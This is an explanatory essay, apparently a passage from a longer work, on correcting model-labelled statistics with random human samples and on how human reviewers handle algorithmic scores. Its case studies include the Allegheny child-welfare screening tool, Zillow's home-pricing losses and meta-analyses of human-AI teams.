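If the office had used only the human labels, it would have published 10.0%, give or take 1.9 points. To get the margin down to 1.5 points, people would have had to label about 500 more records. In the applications that Angelopoulos and colleagues tested, the saving in labels ranged from about 15% for a study of gene expression to 60% for one of protein structure. In every application, treating the model's predictions as true produced an interval that missed the right answer.

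A poor model can make the estimate worse. If the model had added 75 records and missed 50, the gap would still be 2.5 points, but the margin would be about 2.2 points, wider than with people alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing how much weight to give the model. The corrected share can also be written as *h* − (*m* − *M*), and *PPI++* multiplies the part in brackets by the weight, which is close to 0 for a useless model. With the original 59 disagreements, the best weight is about 0.64, which gives 9.7%, give or take 1.3 points.

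### What the correction assumes

The correction assumes nothing about how the model works or how accurate it is. Its assumptions are about the sample:

- Chance alone decides which records people label, and the sample comes from the same records as the total.
- The model did not learn from the sampled labels, since it would then look better on them than on the rest. (Egami and colleagues get round this by splitting the labelled records into groups and training on some groups to predict the others.)
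- The human labels are right. Anchoring on the model's labels would make the measured gap too small.
- The sample contains enough disagreements for the usual approximation to hold.

The last condition limits how finely an office can break down its figures. A sample of 1,000 contains on average one record from a category that makes up 0.1% of cases, so it can barely correct the count for that category. For the same reason, a correction that works well for a national total may be of little use for a single state or industry.

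### Why checking the doubtful cases is not enough

Organisations often have people review only the records on which a model has low confidence. This is a good way to improve individual records, since most errors should be there, but it's a poor way to estimate the error in the total.

Suppose the model is unsure about 20,000 of the 100,000 records and confident about the other 80,000. It counts a net 1,500 too many falls in the unsure group and 1,000 too many in the confident group, so the true share is 9.5%. Leaving chance aside, the office could get four answers.

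| What the office does | Published share |
|---|---|
| Samples only unsure records and subtracts the gap from the whole total | 4.5% |
| Corrects all the unsure records and leaves the confident ones | 10.5% |
| Samples 600 unsure and 400 confident records and pools them | 7.0% |
| Takes the same two samples but scales each up to its own group | 9.5% |

The second approach leaves 1,000 errors in the total, and nobody has checked any of the records that contain them. In the third, people have reviewed enough records to correct the total, but the sample over-represents low-confidence records, which make up 60% of the sample and only 20% of all records. The fourth works because the office knows each record's chance of selection (3% for low-confidence records, 0.5% for high-confidence ones) and uses it to weight the results.

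The method of Egami and colleagues, design-based supervised learning, turns this into a general rule. Let *g* be the predicted label for a record and π its chance of selection. If nobody checks the record, it counts as *g*. If a person labels it *Y*, it counts as

*g* + (*Y* − *g*)/π

A record that the model labelled confidently and that has a 0.5% chance of selection represents 200 records, so its correction counts 200 times. The average over all records is the corrected share. When every record has the same chance of selection and *g* is the model's label, the corrected share equals *M* − (*m* − *h*).

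Every record must have a known, nonzero chance (π) of being checked. If the office never checks records the model is confident about, their π is zero, and no weighting can make up for the missing information. The Bureau's threshold creates the same problem, because the codes that staff assign below it don't show how often the model's codes above it are wrong. To find out, experts would have to recode a random sample, even a small one, of the records above the threshold without seeing the model's codes.

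### Conclusions drawn from uncorrected labels

Researchers often use a model's labels to compare groups, for example to test whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such comparisons go wrong. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science research and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels with various prompts. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and checked each conclusion against the one the reference labels supported.

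Even the best of these models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models did so for half. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology. It was highest, close to 70%, when the true result was near the threshold for statistical significance, where a few changed labels can change whether the result is significant.

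These were 2025 models, and newer ones probably label better. That may reduce the risk less than one would expect, because a model's labelling performance accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in risk, and the choice of prompt for less than 1%. Yet someone who tried several models and prompts and kept the most convenient result could make a nonexistent difference look significant in 94% of cases. A reader who sees only the final labels and a respectable accuracy score can't tell whether this happened.

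Baumann and colleagues also tested the corrections and got less favorable results than Angelopoulos and colleagues. Design-based supervised learning brought false positives down to the expected rate, but the share of real differences it missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. With only 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction.

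A small human sample often cannot establish a small difference, and the model's uncorrected labels only appeared to establish one. The correction narrows the margin of error only when the model's labels closely follow the human ones. An office that wants one total and can obtain 1,000 human labels is in a much better position than a researcher with 100 who is looking for a small difference between groups.

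### Eight set-ups of one model

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) examines how changing only the set-up affects published totals. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. Some included worked examples, and one asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy against existing human labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different topics from different set-ups.

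The totals also varied across the eight set-ups. The same five topics were always the largest, but the share for government operations ranged from 13.2% to 17.0%, and international affairs had a larger share in three set-ups. The share for government operations in the human labels was 17.4%, higher than in any of the set-ups.

Agreement between the set-ups was weak evidence that they were right. For each of 191 questions, all eight chose the same topic, but the human label was different. If an organisation reported accuracy only for the questions on which all eight agreed, its main set-up's accuracy would appear to rise from 69.6% to 79.0%, even though no labels had changed.

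Yorke then applied a common rule that sends human reviewers any answer with a confidence score below a threshold, here 0.99. No reviewers took part, so the experiment shows only which answers would have reached them. The main set-up would have sent them 36.0% of its answers, while the one that reasoned step by step would have sent only 0.9%. The highest share among all eight set-ups was 41.0%.

These percentages limit the catch rate. In the main set-up, 83.6% of the answers that skipped review matched the human labels. About a third of all mismatches were therefore among answers that no reviewer would have seen, so even a perfect reviewer could have caught only two-thirds. With step-by-step reasoning, a perfect reviewer would have caught less than 2% of mismatches, yet an organisation using either set-up could truthfully say that people review every uncertain answer.

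The extreme result is partly due to how Yorke extracted the scores. When the model reasons first, her procedure may read the score before the model reaches its final answer, so the result does not prove that reasoning makes models overconfident. But an organisation could easily make the same mistake, and its staff would notice only that the review queue was short.

A random sample protects against both problems. If the totals from each of the eight set-ups were corrected against blind human labels, all eight would estimate the same quantity, and a worse set-up would mostly just have a wider margin of error. The protection fails if someone tries all eight and publishes the corrected figure she likes best.

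### Whether anyone has to understand the model

The corrected total can be sound even if nobody knows why the model assigned any of its labels. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this is enough reason to trust an opaque system.

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends trusting AI systems whose workings are not understood in his 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, and were justified because it did work, while plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. London therefore wants careful tests of a system's accuracy for a specific use, and would not give up accuracy to get an explanation.

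Juan Durán and Nico Formanek reach a similar view in *Grounds for Trust*, a 2018 article about computer simulations whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow. They argue that a scientist may believe a result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can include tests against measurements, the process's track record and expert judgment.

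Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disagrees when decisions have serious consequences. In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argues for models that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a points system. She considers it inadequate to add a separate explanation to an opaque model, because the explanation only approximates what the model does and may mislead. She also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful variables.

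The Bureau's experience bears on both of Rudin's points. Its first model added up a weight for each word or pair of words, so staff could in principle see what had pushed a case towards a code. The neural network that replaced it made 24% fewer errors, so the more readable model was less accurate here, though Rudin's claim is about structured data rather than free text. Measure also tried to see which words the network relied on, and the highlighted words often made sense. But the network also gave a lot of weight to the blank filler after the last word, and he could only guess why. This supports Rudin's doubts about explanations.

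**Changing data.** A sample from last year gives no assurance about this year's total if the injuries or the codes have changed. Egami and colleagues exclude cases in which the records of interest aren't available when people do the labelling. Someone who relies on reliability alone must therefore keep drawing new samples, and may not learn that the model has gone wrong until the next one. A readable model could give an earlier warning, since an analyst might notice that it had no weight for a new word such as "covid". But the Bureau's staff didn't need to read the model to know that they should code those cases themselves, because they already knew there was a pandemic.

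The correction moves the model's total towards the one people would have reached by coding everything themselves, mistakes included. A readable model doesn't solve this, because it learns from the same people's labels, although reading it might reveal a mistake they tend to share.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second layer of sampling. Two people label each sampled record, and an expert rules on some of the records. Records on which the two people agree need a known chance of expert review, as do those on which they disagree, because two people can agree on a wrong label.

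Suppose the two people agree on 900 of the 1,000 records, and the expert checks a random 90 of those. If she removes two from the category, those two represent 20 of the 1,000 records, so the human share falls by two points, more than the whole margin of 1.5. In experiments with simulated data and Wikipedia comments, using the ordinary labels together with the expert's reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's alone. The method still treats the expert as right by definition, so for an ambiguous job title it can only estimate the code she would have chosen.

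The correction changes the total but not the labels on individual records. In the worked example, the office can defend its 9.5%, but about 5,900 of the 100,000 records still have the wrong label. For the total, understanding the model would add little to a fresh, blind and carefully labelled sample. The office got from the model's 12.0% to 9.5% by subtraction, which readers can check.

Rudin's argument is about decisions on individual cases, where the corrected total does not help. London would not accept the corrected total there either, because he asks for tests of the specific use, and testing the total does not test the labels on individual records. Suppose a safety inspector used the model's labels to choose which employers to visit about falls. About a third of the 12,000 records on her list would not be falls, and she could not use the correction to identify them.

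## Child-welfare risk scores in Allegheny County: reviewers who noticed wrong numbers

Like the safety inspector, staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have to act on individual cases, so a corrected total doesn't help them. When someone reports possible neglect, staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A technical fault made some early scores wrong, which gave researchers a rare chance to study how people handle a machine's mistakes on the job.

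### What the score predicts and who can override it

The first version of the tool combined two statistical models, trained on the county's referrals (its word for these reports) from 2010 to 2014. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) explains that one model estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. The tool ranked each estimate on a scale from 1 to 20, with about a twentieth of cases at each step, so a score of 20 means roughly the top 5%, not a particular probability. For each referral, staff saw only the highest score across both models and all the children involved.

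Later versions predict only whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Removals depend on what courts and the county's own staff decide, so the score predicts those decisions, and only indirectly whether a child is in danger.

The staff also have the caller's account, and they can open the county's records on everyone in the referral, including past contact with child services, the courts and the jail. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that the tool uses only information that call workers can already see but may not have time to read in detail. Cheng and colleagues report that a caseworker gathers information and makes a recommendation before running the tool, and so without having seen the score. The supervisor who makes the final decision sees both the recommendation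 and the score.

In the first version of the tool, a foster-care score of 18 or more labeled the referral a "mandatory screen-in", but staff could still screen it out if a supervisor approved and recorded the reasons. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes newer rules that hide the number at both ends of the scale. For scores of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the household, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" and the default is to investigate. For scores of 1 to 12 with no child under seven, it shows "low-risk protocol" and the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can change either default and regularly do. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

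### Decisions made with wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the fault. The tool pulled its inputs from county databases each time someone ran it, and some of these queries wrongly returned zero. The county could later recalculate the inputs and work out the correct score. Most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct one, but some were far off. The fault served as a natural experiment, which was useful because researchers could not ethically show call workers false scores on purpose.

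The data run from January 2015, before the tool was in use, to December 2017. De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded referrals with no displayed score, those the law required the county to investigate, and those about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 referrals, with 27,575 records of individual children.

The tool changed which referrals staff screened in. The overall share screened in stayed at about 45% after the county adopted it, probably because the county investigates as many referrals as it has resources for. Among referrals that qualified for the mandatory label, the share rose from 58% to 71%.

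Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in for investigation almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest, so they were not simply following the display. Among referrals that should have had the mandatory label, they screened in about the same share whatever the display showed, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

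The investigators' decisions support the same conclusion. Among the families they visited in the 11 to 15 range, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The score could not have influenced them directly, but they may have reacted to the same family history that the call workers did.

The staff were less good at resisting scores that were too high, which they mostly treated like correct ones. The exception was at the top of the scale. When the tool wrongly showed the mandatory label, they screened in 57% of referrals, compared with 66% of all referrals with the label. They therefore overrode 43% of the false labels, but also about a third of all labels, so an override was only weak evidence that a label was false. (Screening in a referral with a false label isn't necessarily a mistake, since the county investigates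 many families without one.)

### What the natural experiment leaves open

The staff's decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones, but this doesn't prove that anyone noticed a wrong number, because a call worker who never looked at the score could produce the same pattern. The fault replaced parts of a family's record with zeros, so it should have lowered scores most for families with a lot on record. Anyone who read such a record would have been worried whatever score was displayed.

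The jump from 58% to 71% is evidence that staff did not ignore the tool altogether, but it is hard to reconcile with another result. If the displayed label caused the jump, referrals that wrongly lacked the label should have stayed near 58%, yet staff screened them in about as often as the rest. Perhaps those families had especially alarming allegations, or there were too few of them to show a difference. Staff may also have learned which kinds of family score highly and begun to use that knowledge even when the label was missing.

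The study also does not report that call workers discovered the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have done so if the tool had displayed its inputs, although a neat summary could also have discouraged them from opening the original records. According to Cheng and colleagues, the wrong scores continued for about a year and a half. Staff can evidently make good decisions in individual cases while a systematic error persists. The county could have caught this error sooner by regularly recalculating a sample of live scores from the original records.

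The study compares each score with the one the model would have produced from the right inputs. This comparison can identify errors caused by bad data, but not cases where the model works as designed and still misstates a family's risk. The study is therefore evidence about how well reviewers resist errors from corrupted inputs, which may be much easier to spot than a flaw in the model.

### Why the wrong scores did less harm than they could have

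De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the staff's working conditions, so their explanations are hypotheses. The most plausible is that staff had information the tool lacked. They could open the correct records while the tool was reading zeros, and they knew what the caller had said, which the tool never used. According to the Department of Human Services' summary of interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, call workers used details of the allegation to build an explanation of each case, then decided whether to rely on the score.

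*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found similar reasoning in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they disagreed with the tool, they said that it put too much weight on the past and didn't know the context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match it. This makes them hard to mislead with a bad score, but a caseworker who always explains disagreement this way may resist good scores just as readily.

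Experience may also explain why the Allegheny staff noticed wrong scores, because they had learned to screen referrals before the tool existed. If that experience was decisive, staff hired since 2016 should be more likely to follow a wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised this question but had no data to answer it. The county could test it by comparing staff by date of hire.

The staff also used their discretion, disagreeing with the scores about a third of the time in the tool's first years, according to an Associated Press report published by the Pulitzer Center. But some of the people Kawakami and colleagues interviewed felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. The need for a supervisor's approval does not seem to have been a serious obstacle, since staff resisted high scores most where the mandatory label appeared. That may be because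 the label made two people look at the case carefully.

Nobody measured how long staff spent on each case. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that having time to inspect records likely helped, but the county introduced the tool partly because call workers could not efficiently review everything available. Its intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day. Staff may have had time to spot a previous removal in a family's file but not to weigh hundreds of other entries. Making a recommendation before seeing the score may also have protected them from anchoring on it, but the study did not test this.

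The reviewers probably noticed the wrong scores without understanding how the tool worked. The staff whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed did not know which data it used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly altered data to find out. This supports the view of London, and of Durán and Formanek, that people can use an opaque process sensibly, provided they have another way to check its results.

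### Reviewers who know only what the model knows

Ben Green and Yiling Chen's experiment in *Disparate Interactions* (2019) had much less encouraging results. They recruited 554 people online, who each read short profiles of 25 criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant, if released before trial, would miss a court date or be arrested. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and participants could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's.

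Green and Chen's follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), had more than a thousand participants and added predictions about loans. It also tested several ways of presenting the score, including with an explanation and with feedback on how earlier cases turned out. People predicted better with the score than without it, but however it was presented, they remained poor judges of accuracy and did not rely on the score more when it performed better.

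Predicting risk is hard for anyone. In a related experiment reported in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants predicted risk for 50 defendants, some with an algorithm's advice. Their accuracy bonus averaged $2.31, out of $3 for perfect predictions. Answering "50%" for every defendant would have earned $2.25.

The laboratory participants were not professionals, and no child's safety depended on their answers. They also had almost no relevant information that the algorithm lacked, because it already had everything useful in a defendant's profile. The Allegheny staff, by contrast, had the call and the correct records.

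Suppose a model gives each of 100 families a 30% chance of a removal, and 30 removals follow. One measure of the model's error is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a removal, 0 for none). The model scores 0.21, and lower is better. Now suppose a reviewer raises the predicted probability to 50% for half of the families and lowers it to 10% for the other half.

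If she heard something in the calls that separates the families correctly, so that the true rates in the two halves are 50% and 10%, her adjustments lower the error to 0.17. If she knows nothing that the model hasn't already used well, and in effect splits the families at random, the same adjustments raise it to 0.25.

A reviewer with no information beyond the model's data can still help if the model uses that data badly. But if the model makes good use of everything she knows, her changes can only add noise. An organisation that cites human review as a reason to trust a forecast should therefore be able to name the information the reviewer has that the model lacks.

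In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in Colorado by randomly varying whether child-protection workers could see the score. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access to the score reduced the number of children hospitalised with injuries, and the pattern suggested that workers who had it could concentrate on other important parts of the allegation. If so, the score was most useful as a summary of the records, because it let workers focus on what the records didn't contain.

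### The dispute over racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues compared the Allegheny staff's decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every referral that the tool scored 15 or higher. The gap between the shares of Black and white children screened in for investigation was 20 percentage points under that policy and 9 points in practice. The researchers also observed and interviewed 13 staff, and concluded from this that workers narrowed the gap by considering each case as a whole and allowing for the tool's limitations.

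The county objected to the data, which contained errors such as duplicate identities for some children, and supplied a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues reran the whole analysis on the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
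| Staff with tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Tool alone, new data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with tool, new data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool, new data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The main result held, but the new data weakened one reason for choosing a threshold of 15, that the policy would investigate about as many children as the staff did. In the new data, the policy would investigate about 59% of Black and white children, while the staff investigated 47%. A stricter policy that investigated only referrals with the mandatory label would cover 27% and still have a gap of 11.7 points. The staff's gap is smaller than the gap under either policy, so the choice of threshold doesn't account for the result.

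The tool's decisions were right more often than the staff's in the original data (51.0% of children versus 46.5%) but less often in the new data (48.4% versus 50.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was more accurate. The measure was doubtful anyway, because it counted an investigation as right if a removal or another report followed, and deciding to investigate affects the chance of both.

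Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to work without people. They used 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019 to study what changed after the county introduced the tool. Before then, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in referrals involving Black children. The tool narrowed this gap by about 3 points. This estimate assumes that the rates for the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Wrong decisions in both directions also became less common for both groups, although this measure again relied on later removals.

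Both findings can be true if staff using the tool had a smaller gap than either the tool alone or staff alone. But the explanations differ. Cheng and colleagues credit the staff's departures from the tool, while Rittenhouse and colleagues found the effect concentrated among high-risk referrals, where the tool preselects an investigation. A smaller gap also doesn't show that the right children received help, since needs may differ between the groups.

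Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who wrote the 2026 evaluation with a third author, also helped develop the tool. A separate evaluation, which the county commissioned from Stanford University researchers, found that about a third of the screening gap disappeared. The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), attributes the results to the tool together with other changes in policy and practice. It also shows the risk of crediting the tool alone, since the chance that an investigation led to an open case fell nearly as much for referrals the county had to investigate regardless (18.4%) as for those that used the score (20%).

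The county still describes the tool as in use. *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (WESA, January 2023) reported concerns that the tool could discriminate against families with disabilities. The evidence on how staff use it is ageing, and even the 2026 evaluation includes no referrals after September 2019. The county Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that staff use the score alongside their own expertise, which the research supports. But it also says that the score estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years", when the model predicts a court-ordered removal.

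## House-price estimates: overriding and adjusting a model's number

Someone checking a house-price estimate can often replace the model's number with her own or move it part of the way towards hers, whereas call workers in Allegheny County could set a score aside but not change it. Zillow, the American property website, used a model and human checkers to price homes for Zillow Offers, a service that bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. The company lost a great deal of money and decided to close the service in November 2021.

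### What Zillow's accounts establish

When it announced the closure, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). The write-down averages about $31,000 per home bought that quarter, or roughly 8% of Zillow's average selling price.

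Zillow's annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*) lists $407.9 million in write-downs for the year and a pre-tax loss of $881.5 million in the home-buying segment. The write-downs therefore make up less than half of the loss. The segment had also lost $320.3 million in 2020, when it sold about a third as many homes, so it was losing money well before the summer of 2021.

A write-down is an estimate, because it compares the price paid with a newer forecast of the selling price. In November, Zillow expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, but its full-year write-downs were only about $104 million higher than the third-quarter figure. The forecast and the write-downs may not cover exactly the same losses, but Zillow seems to have overestimated prices in the summer and then underestimated them in the autumn.

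Outside analysts also saw signs of overpaying. According to BloombergQuint, KeyBanc analysts found that Zillow had listed two-thirds of the homes they examined for less than it paid, at an average discount of 4.5%. Fortune (2021) described a Bank of America check of more than 300 homes. In Austin, Zillow's purchase prices implied that the homes had gained 27% a year since they last sold, while local prices had risen by an average of 6% a year over five years. That comparison is weaker because a five-year average understates how fast prices rose during the pandemic. Sales of similar homes in the same month would have been a fairer comparison.

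### Who changed the model's number

Parker and Putzier's Wall Street Journal report *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (2021) described how hard it was for the company to get its algorithm right. According to current and former employees, Zillow hired more than 100 pricing analysts to double-check the algorithm's numbers against sales of comparable homes, which reduced the risk of overpaying. How far an analyst could move an offer is less clear, because accounts of what happened inside the company come mostly from unnamed staff and a lawsuit.

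Inman (2021) relayed claims that anonymous employees made to Business Insider about "Project Ketchup", Zillow's effort to catch up with a larger rival, Opendoor. In a complaint on behalf of shareholders, the law firm Kessler Topaz alleges that managers thought the model was pricing homes too low for Zillow to meet its volume targets. They then allegedly put "overlays" on the algorithm, which made Zillow overpay, while employees repeatedly raised concerns.

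A complaint gives only one side's case, but Zillow's chief financial officer told analysts on a call, "We made a decision that we needed to increase our acquisition pace" (quoted in The Real Deal, 2021). This confirms that managers wanted to buy faster, but not that they raised the model's prices to do it.

If the allegation is true, managers overrode the model for many homes at once, so the losses did not come simply from people trusting an algorithm too much. Zillow could still have said truthfully that people checked its prices. An analyst comparing one offer with nearby sales might have caught a bad price, but she could not have reversed the policy.

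Zillow's public explanation also changed. When it stopped making new offers in October, it blamed limited capacity to renovate and process homes. News soon followed that the company was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). In the closure announcement, chief executive Rich Barton blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". The annual report gives both reasons, along with the pandemic and shortages of labour and supplies.

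### Model error and a changing market

A write-down combines several kinds of error. Suppose a model values a home at $390,000, managers add $10,000 and the company pays $400,000. Comparable sales that week suggest the home is worth $385,000. Three months later, the market has weakened and the home will sell for only $370,000. The company has lost $30,000, of which $10,000 came from the managers' adjustment, $5,000 from the model's valuation and $15,000 from the change in the market.

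Making this split requires the model's original figure, the adjustment and a valuation from the day of purchase, but the accounts contain only the combined loss. Barton's explanation is about forecasting the market and the shareholders' is about the adjustment, and the same $30,000 could have resulted from either.

A company that buys homes at a model's price can also overpay because owners choose which offers to accept, even if the model's average error across all homes is low. Suppose three homes are each worth $400,000, and a model that is right on average values them at $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000. If the owners know what their homes are worth and the company offers the model's price, the first owner refuses and the other two accept. The company then pays an average of $410,000 for homes worth $400,000 each.

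One employee told Business Insider that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50% to 60%. If so, the acceptance rate was a warning that offers were too high, but an analyst checking one home at a time would not have seen it.

### Whether seeing inside the model helps

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people notice a pricing model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments.

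The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups saw predictions from a model that used either two or eight features of the apartment, and they saw either the model's full formula or only its answer. The fifth group had no model. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The two-feature and eight-feature models each explained 82% of the variation in prices, and the researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions were the same.

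Two unusual one-bedroom apartments followed ten ordinary apartments. One had two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers invented, had three. The model priced both too high because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's estimates, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who had the opaque eight-feature model. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results.

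All four groups with a model also seem to have anchored on its number, since they valued the odd apartments more highly than the group without one. For the two-bathroom apartment, which had a real sale price, their estimates were more accurate than the model's but less accurate than those of people without a model. On ordinary apartments, the model made people more accurate, but they would have been more accurate still if they had accepted its estimate.

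In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. Seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who got the warning moved further from the model's inflated prices, and again it made no clear difference whether they could see the formula. The evidence for the warning is stronger because the researchers assigned it at random within one experiment, while the evidence for estimating first comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways.

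Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people had so much to look at in the formula that they overlooked the odd layout. This weakens one argument for the readable models that Rudin favours, at least when someone reviews one price at a time. But the researchers had found the model's weakness by reading its formula, which showed them how much it added for a bathroom and therefore what sort of apartment it would misprice. A readable formula may be more useful for designing tests of a model than for approving its estimates.

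The participants were not professional valuers, who would probably have noticed a home with three bathrooms but only one bedroom. A warning also works only if a person or another program can tell which cases are unusual. Orchard, a property start-up, took a similar approach. Its automated system handled about 70% of the valuation process, and people stepped in when there were too few comparable homes, according to The Real Deal. Staff could still miss a home if the system gave it a wrong price with high confidence. The same problem arises when people recode only the injury records that a model coded with low confidence.

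### Which adjustments help

Let *m* be the model's estimate, *y* the true outcome and *a* the amount by which a person adjusts the estimate. The model's error is *e* = *y* − *m*, and the error after the adjustment is *e* − *a*. The adjustment helps when

|*e* − *a*| < |*e*|

Adjusting a model's estimate brings it closer to the sale price when the adjustment is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the model's error. If a home will sell for $20,000 more than the model predicts, raising the estimate by any amount less than $40,000 makes it more accurate, and lowering it makes it less accurate.

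A small adjustment in the right direction seldom overshoots, so it should almost always make an estimate slightly more accurate. If small adjustments make a set of estimates worse, people must often be adjusting in the wrong direction, unless the model's errors are also tiny.

Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues studied such adjustments in their 2009 article *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies where planners could change software's predictions of product demand. In three of the companies, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to improve it most, while small ones often reduced it.

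Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues took this as a sign of optimism. The difference between large and small changes probably comes from what the planner knows. A planner who doubles a forecast may know about a promotion missing from the software's data, whereas one who adds 2% may only feel that the number looks low.

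Zillow's alleged overlays fit the least successful pattern. They raised prices, and according to the complaint, this was done to meet a volume target, not because managers knew something about particular homes. House prices are not product demand, so the findings may not carry over exactly, but a company can learn which kinds of adjustment work for it by keeping the model's original figure and the reason for each change.

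### Better than people, worse than the model

A company that says experts adjusted its model's estimates suggests that the result is better than the experts or the model would produce alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines more than 300 results from over 100 experiments to test whether this is usually true. To compare results measured in different units, it uses Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two groups' average performance by the standard deviation.

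People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. The apartment experiments showed the same pattern. Adjusting the model's answer made it worse on ordinary apartments, where the model beat people, and better on the unusual two-bathroom apartment, where people beat the model.

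The experiments in that analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by a similar margin, 0.53. They still did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), so more capable AI had not removed the problem.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI working alone. Without that test, researchers could not tell whether people made the AI's answers worse. Results also varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular use. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But these comparisons are exploratory. The explanation result also does not contradict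 the apartment experiments, which tested whether people notice large mistakes.

AI also produced the 2026 numbers, and people reviewed them. AI agents searched for papers, screened 15,495 records, read the promising ones and extracted the results. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Even if they had found no mistakes at a stage, its true error rate could have been almost 10%. A second AI agent from a different model family checked more papers and mostly agreed, but different models can make the same mistakes.

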